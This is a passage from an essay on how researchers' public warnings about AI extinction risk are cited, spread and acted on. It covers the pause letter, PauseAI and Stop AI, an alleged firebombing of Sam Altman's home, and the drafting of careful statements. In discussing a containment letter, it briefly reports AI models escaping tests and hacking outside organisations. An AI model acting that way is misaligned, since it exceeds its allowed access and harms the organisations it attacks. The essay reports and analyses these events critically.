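Larger samples would not easily solve the problem either. Hoes and Gilardi did not ask about violence, but suppose they had followed all 10,800 participants for years and none had attacked anyone. That record would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate higher than about one attacker in 3,600 people. At a rate just below that, there would be more than 250 attackers among a million readers of a headline. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that an alarming headline doubles each reader's chance of attacking someone from one in a million to two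 in a million. Researchers would need about 24 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, and would have to monitor all of them for crimes.

Epidemiologists study rare diseases by starting with the patients and working backwards. Researchers could study attackers the same way, using court records and seized phones to find out what each had read, and comparing them with people of the same age, town and opinions who never attacked anyone. There would be few cases, and police seldom seize the phones of peaceful people, but the study could at least show whether attackers had read more alarming warnings than the comparison group, or had read the same ones and differed in some other way.

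## AI researchers and the groups that act on their warnings

The campaign to pause AI development began with a letter that offended some of the researchers it cited. In the letter, dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked AI developers to stop work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,800 people had signed by the end of the month, including Elon Musk, whose foundation was the institute's main funder.

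### Citing people who disagree

The letter claimed that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks to humanity, and cited twelve pieces of research. One was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that a language model strings likely words together without understanding them, and warned that such models repeat the prejudices in their training text and that people mistake fluent output for thought.

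According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the four authors accused the letter's writers of "fearmongering and AI hype". Mitchell said the letter treated questionable ideas as given, and that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* blames the harm on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. The authors therefore disagreed with the letter about what the problem was, who was to blame and what should be done, although both sides thought language models were dangerous.

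Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the citation. "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence," he told Reuters. Scholars do use citations this way, without implying agreement with everything in the source. But the claim was about AI with human-competitive intelligence, and the four authors thought it a mistake to attribute understanding to language models, so they agreed at most with the part about risk.

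An open letter persuades people differently from a paper because it relies on names. A newspaper reader who hears that a letter has 1,800 signatures and twelve references may well assume that the cited researchers support it too. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, agreed with some of the letter but objected to the way it cited her. Her paper had argued that AI did not need to reach human level to be dangerous, because present-day AI could already affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was also cited, stood by the letter.

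The institute could have avoided most of this quarrel by emailing the researchers behind twelve works it cited, before publishing the letter, or by adding that some of them drew other conclusions. The objectors corrected the record within days, while the letter was still news, whereas the actuaries whose table inspired 4 Billion Dead gave their clearest denial a year and a half late. The quick correction separated the objectors' names from the demand for a pause. That was all they could fairly do, since they had no right to stop other people from asking for one.

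### PauseAI and Stop AI

The companies did not pause, but in May 2023 Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, taking its name from the letter, as Goldman (2026) recounts in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and now has chapters in many countries. It wants to halt what it calls "dangerous frontier AI", with no six-month limit. The Future of Life Institute has become its largest single funder. The institute can make its money depend on changes to the campaign, which gives it more influence than the dam engineers had over theirs, since they could only ask strangers to change a leaflet.

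A separate organisation, PauseAI US, is led by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology. Two of its activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to break the law in protest, which PauseAI explicitly rejects. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which protested against OpenAI and promised to remain non-violent. Reichstadter had a long record of such actions and once climbed a bridge in Washington, D.C., in a protest over abortion rights. He also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

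In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to non-violence.

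By expelling the two men, Elmore gave PauseAI a clear answer for reporters, and the experiments on radical flanks suggest that a moderate group loses little when the public sees it as separate. But expulsion also brings together the people who most want to break the law and leaves them with fewer colleagues to argue against them. Most people who commit civil disobedience never hurt anyone, and Hall's resistance shows that Stop AI had its own defenders of non-violence. PauseAI could still have kept in touch with the men it expelled. The groups' similar names also made them hard to tell apart, since Goldman had to explain in April 2026 which was which.

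Both groups are small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended the Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March 2026. Their size makes it easier for leaders to know their members, but a public online forum is open to people the leaders never meet.

### The attack on Altman's home

Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, is accused of attacking Sam Altman's home and is presumed innocent. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) sets out the FBI's allegations. At about 3.37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, he allegedly threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone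 inside. Neither incident injured anyone.

Police say they found kerosene, incendiary devices and a three-part document on him. The first part listed the names and addresses of apparent AI executives and investors, and said that an author who urged others to kill "must lead by example". The second was called "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

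Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with possessing an unregistered firearm, which legally includes firebombs, and with attempting to destroy property with explosives. The second charge carries five to twenty years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that California brought eight more charges, including two of attempted murder. The local district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, says the second intended victim was a security guard. The possible state sentences range from 19 years to life, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's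 home* (2026).

His lawyer, the public defender Diamond Ward, calls the case "a property crime at best" and says he was having an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Jenkins replied that the evidence shows an intent to murder. The defendant pleaded not guilty on 5 May. Ward told the Associated Press (2026) that the defendant had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the dangers of AI. In June, police were looking for an unidentified young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might be a co-conspirator, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026), though the call is weak evidence of a plot.

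The last reported hearing was on 8 July. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) says the court heard that the defendant has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not pursuing it. Ward said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether the evidence justifies a trial.

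### His links to the two groups

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public chat server on Discord about two years before the attack. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted 34 messages, attended no events and held no role. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. In December 2025 he wrote that "it's time to actually act", which could have meant lawful protest or violence. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group usually does with banned users, then stopped because investigators might need them.

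He also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Moderators firmly told him it would, and he never posted there again. Stop AI says this happened several months before the attack.

The venture capitalist Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called him a "PauseAI member" and described the attack as the predictable result of an ideology. Someone who joins an open chat server is a member of the server, but most readers will take "PauseAI member" to mean that he belonged to the organisation, which PauseAI denies.

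His question to Stop AI raises a harder problem for moderators. A strict rule keeps violent talk off the forum, but it can also end the only conversation in which somebody might have noticed how he was doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum has 10,000 members and one is planning an attack. The attacker has an even chance of asking about violence, and one in 200 of the others ask too, out of curiosity or as a joke. About fifty harmless people will ask, so anyone who asks has about a one per cent chance of being the attacker. Reporting all of them to the police would be unfair and probably waste officers' time. Moderators could message each of them privately in an afternoon to ask what they meant, and doing so might have helped a young man who was falling ill.

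### The argument over blame

Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser and technology investor, wrote two days after the attack that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite." The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reports that others, including Platformer's columnist, replied that AI executives had often predicted disaster themselves. Publishing a probability of extinction is not incitement by the standards of Mill or the US Supreme Court.

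Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, made a better argument. She accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence, but told Goldman that when prominent figures such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if an anxious young follower does something extreme. In Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026), she says that talk of extinction radicalised Moreno-Gama, not worries about jobs or the environment. The alleged document's reference to "impending extinction" supports her account of what he feared.

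She also pointed to the lockdown at OpenAI in November 2025 as a warning sign. After that, nobody in the field could call violence over AI unimaginable, so by Douglas's standard people who warn about AI had to think about it. But responsibility under that standard also depends on what care would have prevented. Yudkowsky could argue against violence without softening his claim, and in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he argued that terrorism achieves political goals less effectively than non-violence. One commenter there complained that comparing an attack with killing puppies to cure cancer did not address the reasoning of people who think that killing Altman would help. The complaint is fair, because someone who has reasoned their way towards violence needs an answer to that reasoning.

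The defence's account of psychosis could both strengthen and weaken the case for blaming the people whose warnings Moreno-Gama read. An earlier speaker can usually argue that the attacker was an intervening agent, but only if the attacker was sane enough to be responsible for the act. If Moreno-Gama was not, that argument is weaker. But a psychotic reader's behaviour is much harder to foresee, and careful wording is less likely to influence it. Weiss-Blatt and the defence could both be right, since somebody may act on a fear because of an illness and still have got that particular fear from the news.

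According to The AI Daily Brief, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch thinks that activism by non-experts now adds little, because experts are already discussing the risks, and that outbreaks of violence give it serious downsides. Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, found the campaigners' condemnations of violence unconvincing. He compared them to the line "this is not financial advice" and complained that people in the movement call opponents like him murderers and traitors.

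Ball's complaint about name-calling is the strongest part of his case. Campaigners can stop calling executives murderers without weakening their warning, because no estimate of extinction depends on the word. The word also singles out a victim more than a probability does, and it suggests that attacking that person would be self-defence. Ball also asks for sincerity, which no statement can prove. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" on the day it happened. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, wrote that violence would be immoral even if it were effective, whereas some people object only that it backfires. David Krueger, another AI researcher, argued that terrorism would discredit the movement and justify crackdowns on dissent.

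Many people quickly condemned the violence, but most did so only after the attack. Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI. He denied that the AI safety community was to blame, but said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a licence for extreme action, so preventing radicalisation must be "an active, ongoing effort". Such an effort would give Ball better evidence of sincerity than another statement. Moderators could learn to recognise a crisis, and speakers at meetings could explain why attacks are wrong before anybody carries one out.

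### Whether organised protest calms people

PauseAI claims that its existence makes violence less likely. It says that frightened people look for ways to act, and that without peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore, a leader of Stop AI, similarly told Goldman that non-violent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". The less apocalyptic language Abrams argues for would reduce the fear, whereas PauseAI accepts the fear and tries to direct it into peaceful action.

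The two known cases offer little support for the theory that these groups steer frightened people away from violence. Moreno-Gama had found PauseAI and its peaceful campaigns two years earlier but, by the group's own account, took part in none of them. Kirchner was both a protester and a group founder, and allegedly turned against non-violence anyway. But these groups attract people who are frightened of AI, so an attacker motivated by that fear would probably have passed through one even if the groups calm nearly everybody. Nobody counts the members who arrived desperate and took up peaceful work such as calling politicians.

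Lubrano told Dawn that "lone wolf" is not an accurate description of such attackers, because they belong to online communities. If so, PauseAI competes for their attention with other parts of the internet, where some commentators were justifying the attack. On TikTok, Dawn found users comparing the attackers to the suspect in the killing of an American health insurance executive.

Researchers could test the outlet theory without waiting for attacks. They could survey people on the day they join a protest group and again six months later about how afraid they are, whether they think lawful action can work, and whether violence is ever justified. The comparison group would be people who signed up for a meeting but could not attend because it was full. If PauseAI is right, its members should lose some sympathy for violence while staying about as worried about AI. If they become more sympathetic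 to violence than the comparison group, PauseAI is doing harm despite its rules.

### Coxon's warning and its many remedies

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI firms were "gambling with our lives". The post passed 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. He left two months before he would have received his shares in the company, which he said meant he had nothing to gain by exaggerating its power. Several Anthropic and OpenAI researchers supported him publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

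Politicians and officials attached very different remedies to the post.

- Representative Lori Trahan pointed to a bill that would set up oversight of advanced models.
- Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development.
- A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.
- David Sacks, a presidential adviser who has opposed tighter rules, wanted Anthropic to delay selling its shares to the public until somebody had investigated the claims.
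- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" and thought that the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could limit the harm.

The scientist Gary Marcus rejected the warning itself. He saw serious risks from cyberattacks and disinformation but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone.

Coxon's argument was not new, so its reach is hard to explain by its content. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with a nearly identical resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024, which had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million in two days. Lichtenberg argues that the public had meanwhile turned against data centres, mainly over electricity bills and other local worries, and was ready to hear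 bad news about AI. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's 150 million views are not evidence for or against the argument.

This counts against Critch's view. If expert warnings spread further once the public already distrusts the industry, non-expert protesters may have helped those warnings spread, although most were protesting against something else.

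The chance that a warning will spread widely also affects how carefully researchers should write. If a resignation post has a one-in-twenty chance of reaching 150 million people and otherwise reaches one million, its expected audience is about 8.5 million, and 7.5 million of that comes from the unlikely case. A researcher who checks the wording only for the likely audience ignores most of the people the post may affect. Coxon could not know how many people his post would reach when he wrote it.

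### The hunger strike and the lawsuit

On 2 December 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, as Pho (2026) reports in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*. A protester's sign there called on the company to stop doing a "really stupid idea", a play on RSI, or recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Some of the people who have given the gravest warnings about AI work for Anthropic. A hunger strike threatens only the person fasting, so the usual condemnation of violence does not fit. But researchers whose warnings persuaded Callender have some reason to care about his health, and they can ask him to eat without retracting those warnings.

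Other campaigners went to court. On 12 November several non-profit organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026), they want to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block work on the most advanced models. They cite the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

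Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of the leaders who have given such warnings, shares the campaigners' view of the danger but opposes the general pause they want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The dam engineers could answer the leaflet by pointing out that they had never mentioned spring, but the plaintiffs need not exaggerate anything Amodei said, so he has to argue that a halt would be worse than his own plan.

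Opponents of a pause usually say that it would bind the companies that obey it and help those that do not, especially in other countries. Supporters reply that governments could extend it by treaty, and that no company should run such a risk while they negotiate. The two sides also disagree about what testing can achieve. A 90-day wait helps if examiners can recognise a dangerous model, but otherwise it only delays the danger. Amodei's own plan at least gives critics something specific to examine, which rejecting the lawsuit alone would not do.

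### AI beside the three earlier cases

| | Nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the warners say? | An arms race will follow unless nations control the bomb together | Some altered microbes may be dangerous, so postpone certain experiments | Emissions must fall fast to limit warming to 1.5°C | Advanced AI may kill everyone; others warned of harms it already does |
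| What did campaigners add? | Unilateral disarmament and illegal sit-downs; the wider public preferred more bombs | Fears of cloning, local bans, lawsuits | "12 years", billions of deaths, net zero by 2025, blocked roads | A halt with no end date, lawbreaking, a lawsuit; one man allegedly tried to kill |
| How did the warners respond? | Some marched, some met privately, one called the fear campaign a failure | Wrote safety rules and opposed permanent laws | Corrected particular claims; some joined the protests | Condemned the attack at once; disagreed about a pause and about the danger |
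| What followed? | Larger arsenals, then a partial test ban | Looser rules and no documented harm | Most slogans survived; one movement reworded its press releases | Bills in Congress and a criminal case, but no halt |

AI differs from the other cases mainly because many of the people warning about the technology are still building it. Some physicists had built the bomb, but the government controlled it by the time they campaigned. Climate scientists do not run the power stations whose emissions they warn about. The biologists are the closest parallel, since they wanted to do the experiments they were worried about, but they stopped those experiments for seven months. AI companies have mostly asked governments to limit the whole industry instead of pausing their own work.

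The dam engineers ask whether they are to blame for the consequences of a statement, but AI executives must also ask whether they are to blame for the danger the statement describes. Feinberg defines recklessness as knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and this definition applies directly to somebody who puts the chance of extinction at ten per cent and keeps building AI. The usual defence is that the risk is reasonable because others would build the same systems less carefully.

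That defence depends on what would happen if a careful company left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 9 per cent if the company stays and 10 per cent if it leaves and careless rivals take its place. Staying is then safer, unless leaving might also shock governments into an agreement that cut the risk to 4 per cent. In that case the company should leave if the chance of an agreement is greater than one in six, because at one in six the risk from leaving is also 9 per cent (10 − 6 × 1/6). Nobody knows that chance, and the people estimating it at the company would lose a lot of money if they put it above one in six and the company left.

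Money also makes the builders less believable. When they warn of danger, critics suspect them of advertising how powerful their product is, as Coxon acknowledged in his remark about his shares. When they ask campaigners to calm down, as OpenAI's Chris Lehane did after the attack on Altman's home, critics suspect them of protecting sales. A biologist in 1975 could answer such suspicions by showing that they had stopped their experiments. A researcher at an AI company can resign, and Coxon's resignation was more convincing because of what he gave up. But if the most worried researchers all leave, the companies will have fewer people who would notice and report a danger.

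## How to word a public statement about AI risk

In July 2026, some weeks before he resigned and accused AI firms of "gambling with our lives", Jacob Coxon signed a much milder open letter by employees of AI companies, "Pacing the Frontier". The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers on the day the letter came out, and Coxon was among the 1,134 people on it. Coxon could choose every word of his later post, but the letter needed wording that more than a thousand people could accept, from researchers who wanted to slow AI development at once to those who thought its pace was not yet dangerous.

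### Five statements and what readers made of them

| Text | What its authors claimed | How certain they were | Remedy | Who signed or wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | No probability or date | None | AI scientists, heads of AI companies, other public figures |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody should build superintelligence yet | No probability | A prohibition with two conditions for lifting it | More than 50,000 people |
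| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Once AI does AI research, progress may outrun people's ability to control it | "A real risk" | Tools for slowing down, in case the world needs them | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | AI models have escaped from tests, and worse will follow unless developers change course | "Will", with no probability | Cutting some models off from the internet, an international body, public incident reports | More than 400 scientists |
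| *International AI Safety Report*, second edition, February 2026 | A survey of the evidence on AI's abilities, dangers and safeguards | Varies by topic | None recommended | More than 100 experts, as authors |

The extinction statement is a single sentence of 22 words. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, the organisers kept it short to unite experts who might disagree about particular dangers or remedies. Their introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. The signers agreed that AI belongs on a list of priorities, but they did not compare the size of the dangers. However, the organisers headed their press release, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023),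 "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which many readers will take as a comparison of size. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign the statement and still disagree with that headline.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a call for a "prohibition" on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The signers wanted it to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in", according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Even the signers disagreed about what they had signed. One called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" in an Asia Times essay. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense", according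 to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called it a moratorium, and Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* called it both a pause and a slowdown.

Both signers had a point. Someone who thinks developers will never meet the conditions will read a conditional prohibition as a ban, while someone who expects them to succeed in a few years will read it as a safety rule. The signed text also did not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how much public support counted as strong.

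"Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but it did not ask anybody to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the signers wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, though sympathetic, was less exact, reporting that the signers had argued that AI development "must be deliberately paced". In September the main sponsors of three state AI laws published a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), calling on the companies to work together immediately. They wrote that coordinated initiatives "to pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. A reader who saw such similar phrases in both letters could easily think that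 the employees shared the lawmakers' opinion.

The containment letter followed a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had hacked outside organisations. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) quotes the scientists' recommendation to airgap "cyber-capable AI models" "in the short term", which means disconnecting them from the internet. The headline of dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026) turned this into a demand to disconnect AI models "until they are proven safe", and Landymore (2026) wrote much the same in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*. That is a far bigger demand, because nobody knows how to prove that a large AI model is safe.

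The scientists also wanted an international body to standardise containment practices and keep a record of failures, as Riehl (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. That headline turned the body into a regulator, and Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) gave it powers of enforcement. The scientists also exaggerated a little. They had good evidence that incidents would continue, but "future incidents will be far more damaging" was a forecast, and "will probably be" would have been more accurate.

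The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, leaves the choice of policy to governments and describes where experts disagree, for example on how likely people are to lose control of AI. It resembles the reports of the UN climate panel. One of those led to the "12 years" slogan, so even a long, careful report can be summarized carelessly.

### Whose probability, and by when

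Bengio once said that nobody should accept even a one per cent chance of a catastrophe such as extinction. That was a level of risk he would refuse to accept, but a hurried reader could easily take it for his estimate of the risk. Drafters who use a number should say which of the two they mean.

Scientists who give a probability should also say whose estimate it is. After "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo updated his published probabilities for several possible futures. He told readers that they were "just my guesses", that his co-authors had different ones, and that the figures did not add up to 100 because other outcomes were possible. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces these notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nobody could honestly present Kokotajlo's numbers as the view of AI researchers in general.

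A group should print its members' differing estimates instead of averaging them, because that is more honest. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme AI risk, describes experts as split between those who see a 2 to 20 per cent chance of AI destroying civilisation and those who see a chance above 90 per cent. If half the signers of a letter said 5 per cent and half said 90 per cent, the average would be 47.5 per cent, which none of them believes.

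Stating a probability of catastrophe gives readers something to weigh, and makes it harder for a campaigner or a critic to claim that the scientists predicted certain doom. But readers may mistake the estimate for a measurement. Engineers can compare a leaking dam with other dams that leaked, whereas superintelligence has no past cases to compare. Some researchers will refuse to sign a text with a number in it for this reason, and others will quote the number without saying whose estimate it is.

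A forecast given as a number of years can also be misread when a story is republished. In October 2025 *Fortune* reported that Bengio expected major risks from AI could appear in five to ten years and advised people to prepare for them sooner. The magazine ran a version of the story again in May 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), with "within 10 years" in the headline. A reader at that point would count to 2036, but Bengio's ten years would have ended in 2035. The headline also applied the ten years to extinction, while the article applied them to "major risks".

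A warning does not go out of date if it ties the danger to a condition instead of a year. "Pacing the Frontier" ties it to the moment when AI can do AI research, which tells readers what to watch for. However, "once AI automates research" frightens fewer people than "by 2031", and people may argue for years about whether the moment has come. A warning that gives a probability also needs a period, because a one in fifty chance that a dam will fail within ten years is very different from a one in fifty chance within a century. Drafters can use a long period, such as this century, which readers are unlikely to mistake for the date of the disaster.

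### Naming a remedy, or admitting disagreement

Including remedies in a public statement reduces the number of people who will sign it. Suppose 400 researchers agree about a danger, and 80 per cent of them accept each of three proposed remedies, independently of the others. If the statement includes all three, about 205 will sign (400 × 0.8³).

Mowshowitz thinks "Pacing the Frontier" strikes the best available compromise between saying more and keeping more signers. The letter says "pace" rather than "pause" or "stop" and asks only for preparation. Soares went through it clause by clause and found it too soft. He would have written that society may need the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz liked the sentence but thought "stop" would have driven away many signers.

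They also disagreed about the phrase "address emerging risks". Soares pointed out that a newspaper reader will think of models that hack companies, while a signer may be thinking of machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz approved of the phrase, replying that it was "maximally ambiguous on purpose". He has a good case if the aim is to start preparations that both kinds of reader would support. But drafters who choose an ambiguous phrase on purpose have foreseen that some readers will misunderstand it, so by Douglas's standard they share responsibility for the misunderstanding.

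Drafters can keep most of the signers without being vague if they report the disagreement. They could ask each signer to tick the remedies they support and print the totals, for example that 310 of 400 want outside testing, 180 want a treaty and 90 want a halt. A campaign for a halt could then claim the support of only 90 signers. The drawback is that opponents will publicise the split, and a newspaper may report that scientists cannot agree.

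The organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" did something similar by letting signers add comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any tools for governing AI would not be "expansive or excessive". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing meant. The Decoder used such comments in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* to show that signing did not mean agreeing. But only 70 of the 1,134 signers on the copied list left one, so the comments don't show how common each opinion was.

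A researcher who has no remedy can say so. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, told a conference in 2023 that he wished he had "a nice simple solution" but did not, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. Bengio said in the same report that simply announcing "We're doomed" would not help. Their remarks are compatible, because a researcher can suggest one modest step, such as reporting incidents publicly, without claiming that it solves the problem.

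### Limits, lawful action and interests

A sentence about what the signers do not endorse can prevent a predictable misreading. For example, signers who want a pause could accept "We are not calling for a pause," which means only that the letter contains no such call, but not "We oppose a pause," which commits every signer to that view. A hurried reader will probably miss the difference, so "Some of us want a pause and some do not" is clearer.

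Drafters can also tell readers what they can lawfully do, which may make violence less tempting if Platformer's columnist is right. "Pacing the Frontier" addressed the US government and did not suggest anything ordinary readers could do. But details such as the date of a hearing soon become outdated, don't help readers in other countries, and may make a scientific warning look like party politics. Drafters can put such details on a web page and update them there, though fewer people will see them.

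Readers also need to know who pays the signers. The copied list of signers gives their employers, led by Anthropic (533 people), OpenAI (330) and Google (191). It also includes 267 anonymous signers, identified only by employer. Anonymity lets junior staff speak, but readers cannot check what an anonymous person stands to gain. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, which the letter itself should have disclosed.

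Financial interests do not always favor the position critics expect. In the 2023 report, Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, dismissed fears of extinction as "detached from the reality" of the technology. Hinton was spreading those fears even though he had invested in Cohere. Anthropic's employees might gain from a slowdown that preserved the company's lead over its rivals, or lose from one that cut its sales. Disclosing such interests lets readers consider both possibilities, but it also gives opponents an easy way to dismiss a warning without answering it.

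### One warning in five drafts

Suppose that 300 AI researchers want to publish a short warning. A volunteer offers this:

> AI will wipe out humanity within five years unless we stop it now.

These 13 words would fit on a placard, and none of the signers knows them to be true. They begin with the certainty:

> AI could wipe out humanity within five years unless we stop it now. Half of the 300 signers put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

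The draft now attributes the number to the people who estimated it, and readers can infer that the other half think the chance is smaller. It has grown to 27 words. People who are certain of doom will find it timid, and some careful researchers will object to the number.

Next they replace the deadline with a condition. They give the probability a long period, so that it still means something:

> AI could wipe out humanity if companies build systems that outperform people at most work before anyone can reliably control them. Half of the 300 signers put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 10 per cent or more.

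At 41 words, this version is too long for a good headline, and it loses signers who expect a disaster within five years. The drafters also have to choose between a conditional and an overall probability. Somebody who thinks there is an even chance that companies will build such systems, and a 20 per cent chance of extinction if they do, puts the overall chance at 10 per cent. The drafters use the overall figure because journalists tend to drop conditions, and "20 per cent" without its condition would be twice what this signer believes.

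The words "unless we stop it now" have also gone, because some signers oppose a halt. They agree on something smaller:

> We disagree about whether to halt AI development, but all of us want governments to require outside testing of the most advanced systems.

The addition brings the statement to 64 words. It loses the signatures of people who oppose any new regulation and of people who think testing is a distraction from a halt, but a campaign for a halt cannot claim the group's support.

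Finally, they add a lawful action, a limit and a disclosure:

> Anyone who agrees can ask their representatives for such a law. Nobody should attack people or property, however great the danger. The signers include 120 people who work for AI companies.

The full text has 93 words, seven times as many as the placard. The sentence about attacks may drive away researchers who support protesters who spray-paint buildings. It also brings up violence, which most readers would not have thought of. The sentence is unlikely to stop an attacker, but the group will already have a position if someone sets a fire.

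A newspaper will print one or two of these sentences, so each should be true on its own. If there is room for only 64 words, the drafters should keep everything up to the remedy, because misreadings of the probability and the remedy are much more common than attacks. The last three sentences should then go on the page that lists the signers.

People who hold the four views of what warners owe would each change the final text.

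| View | Likely wording |
|---|---|
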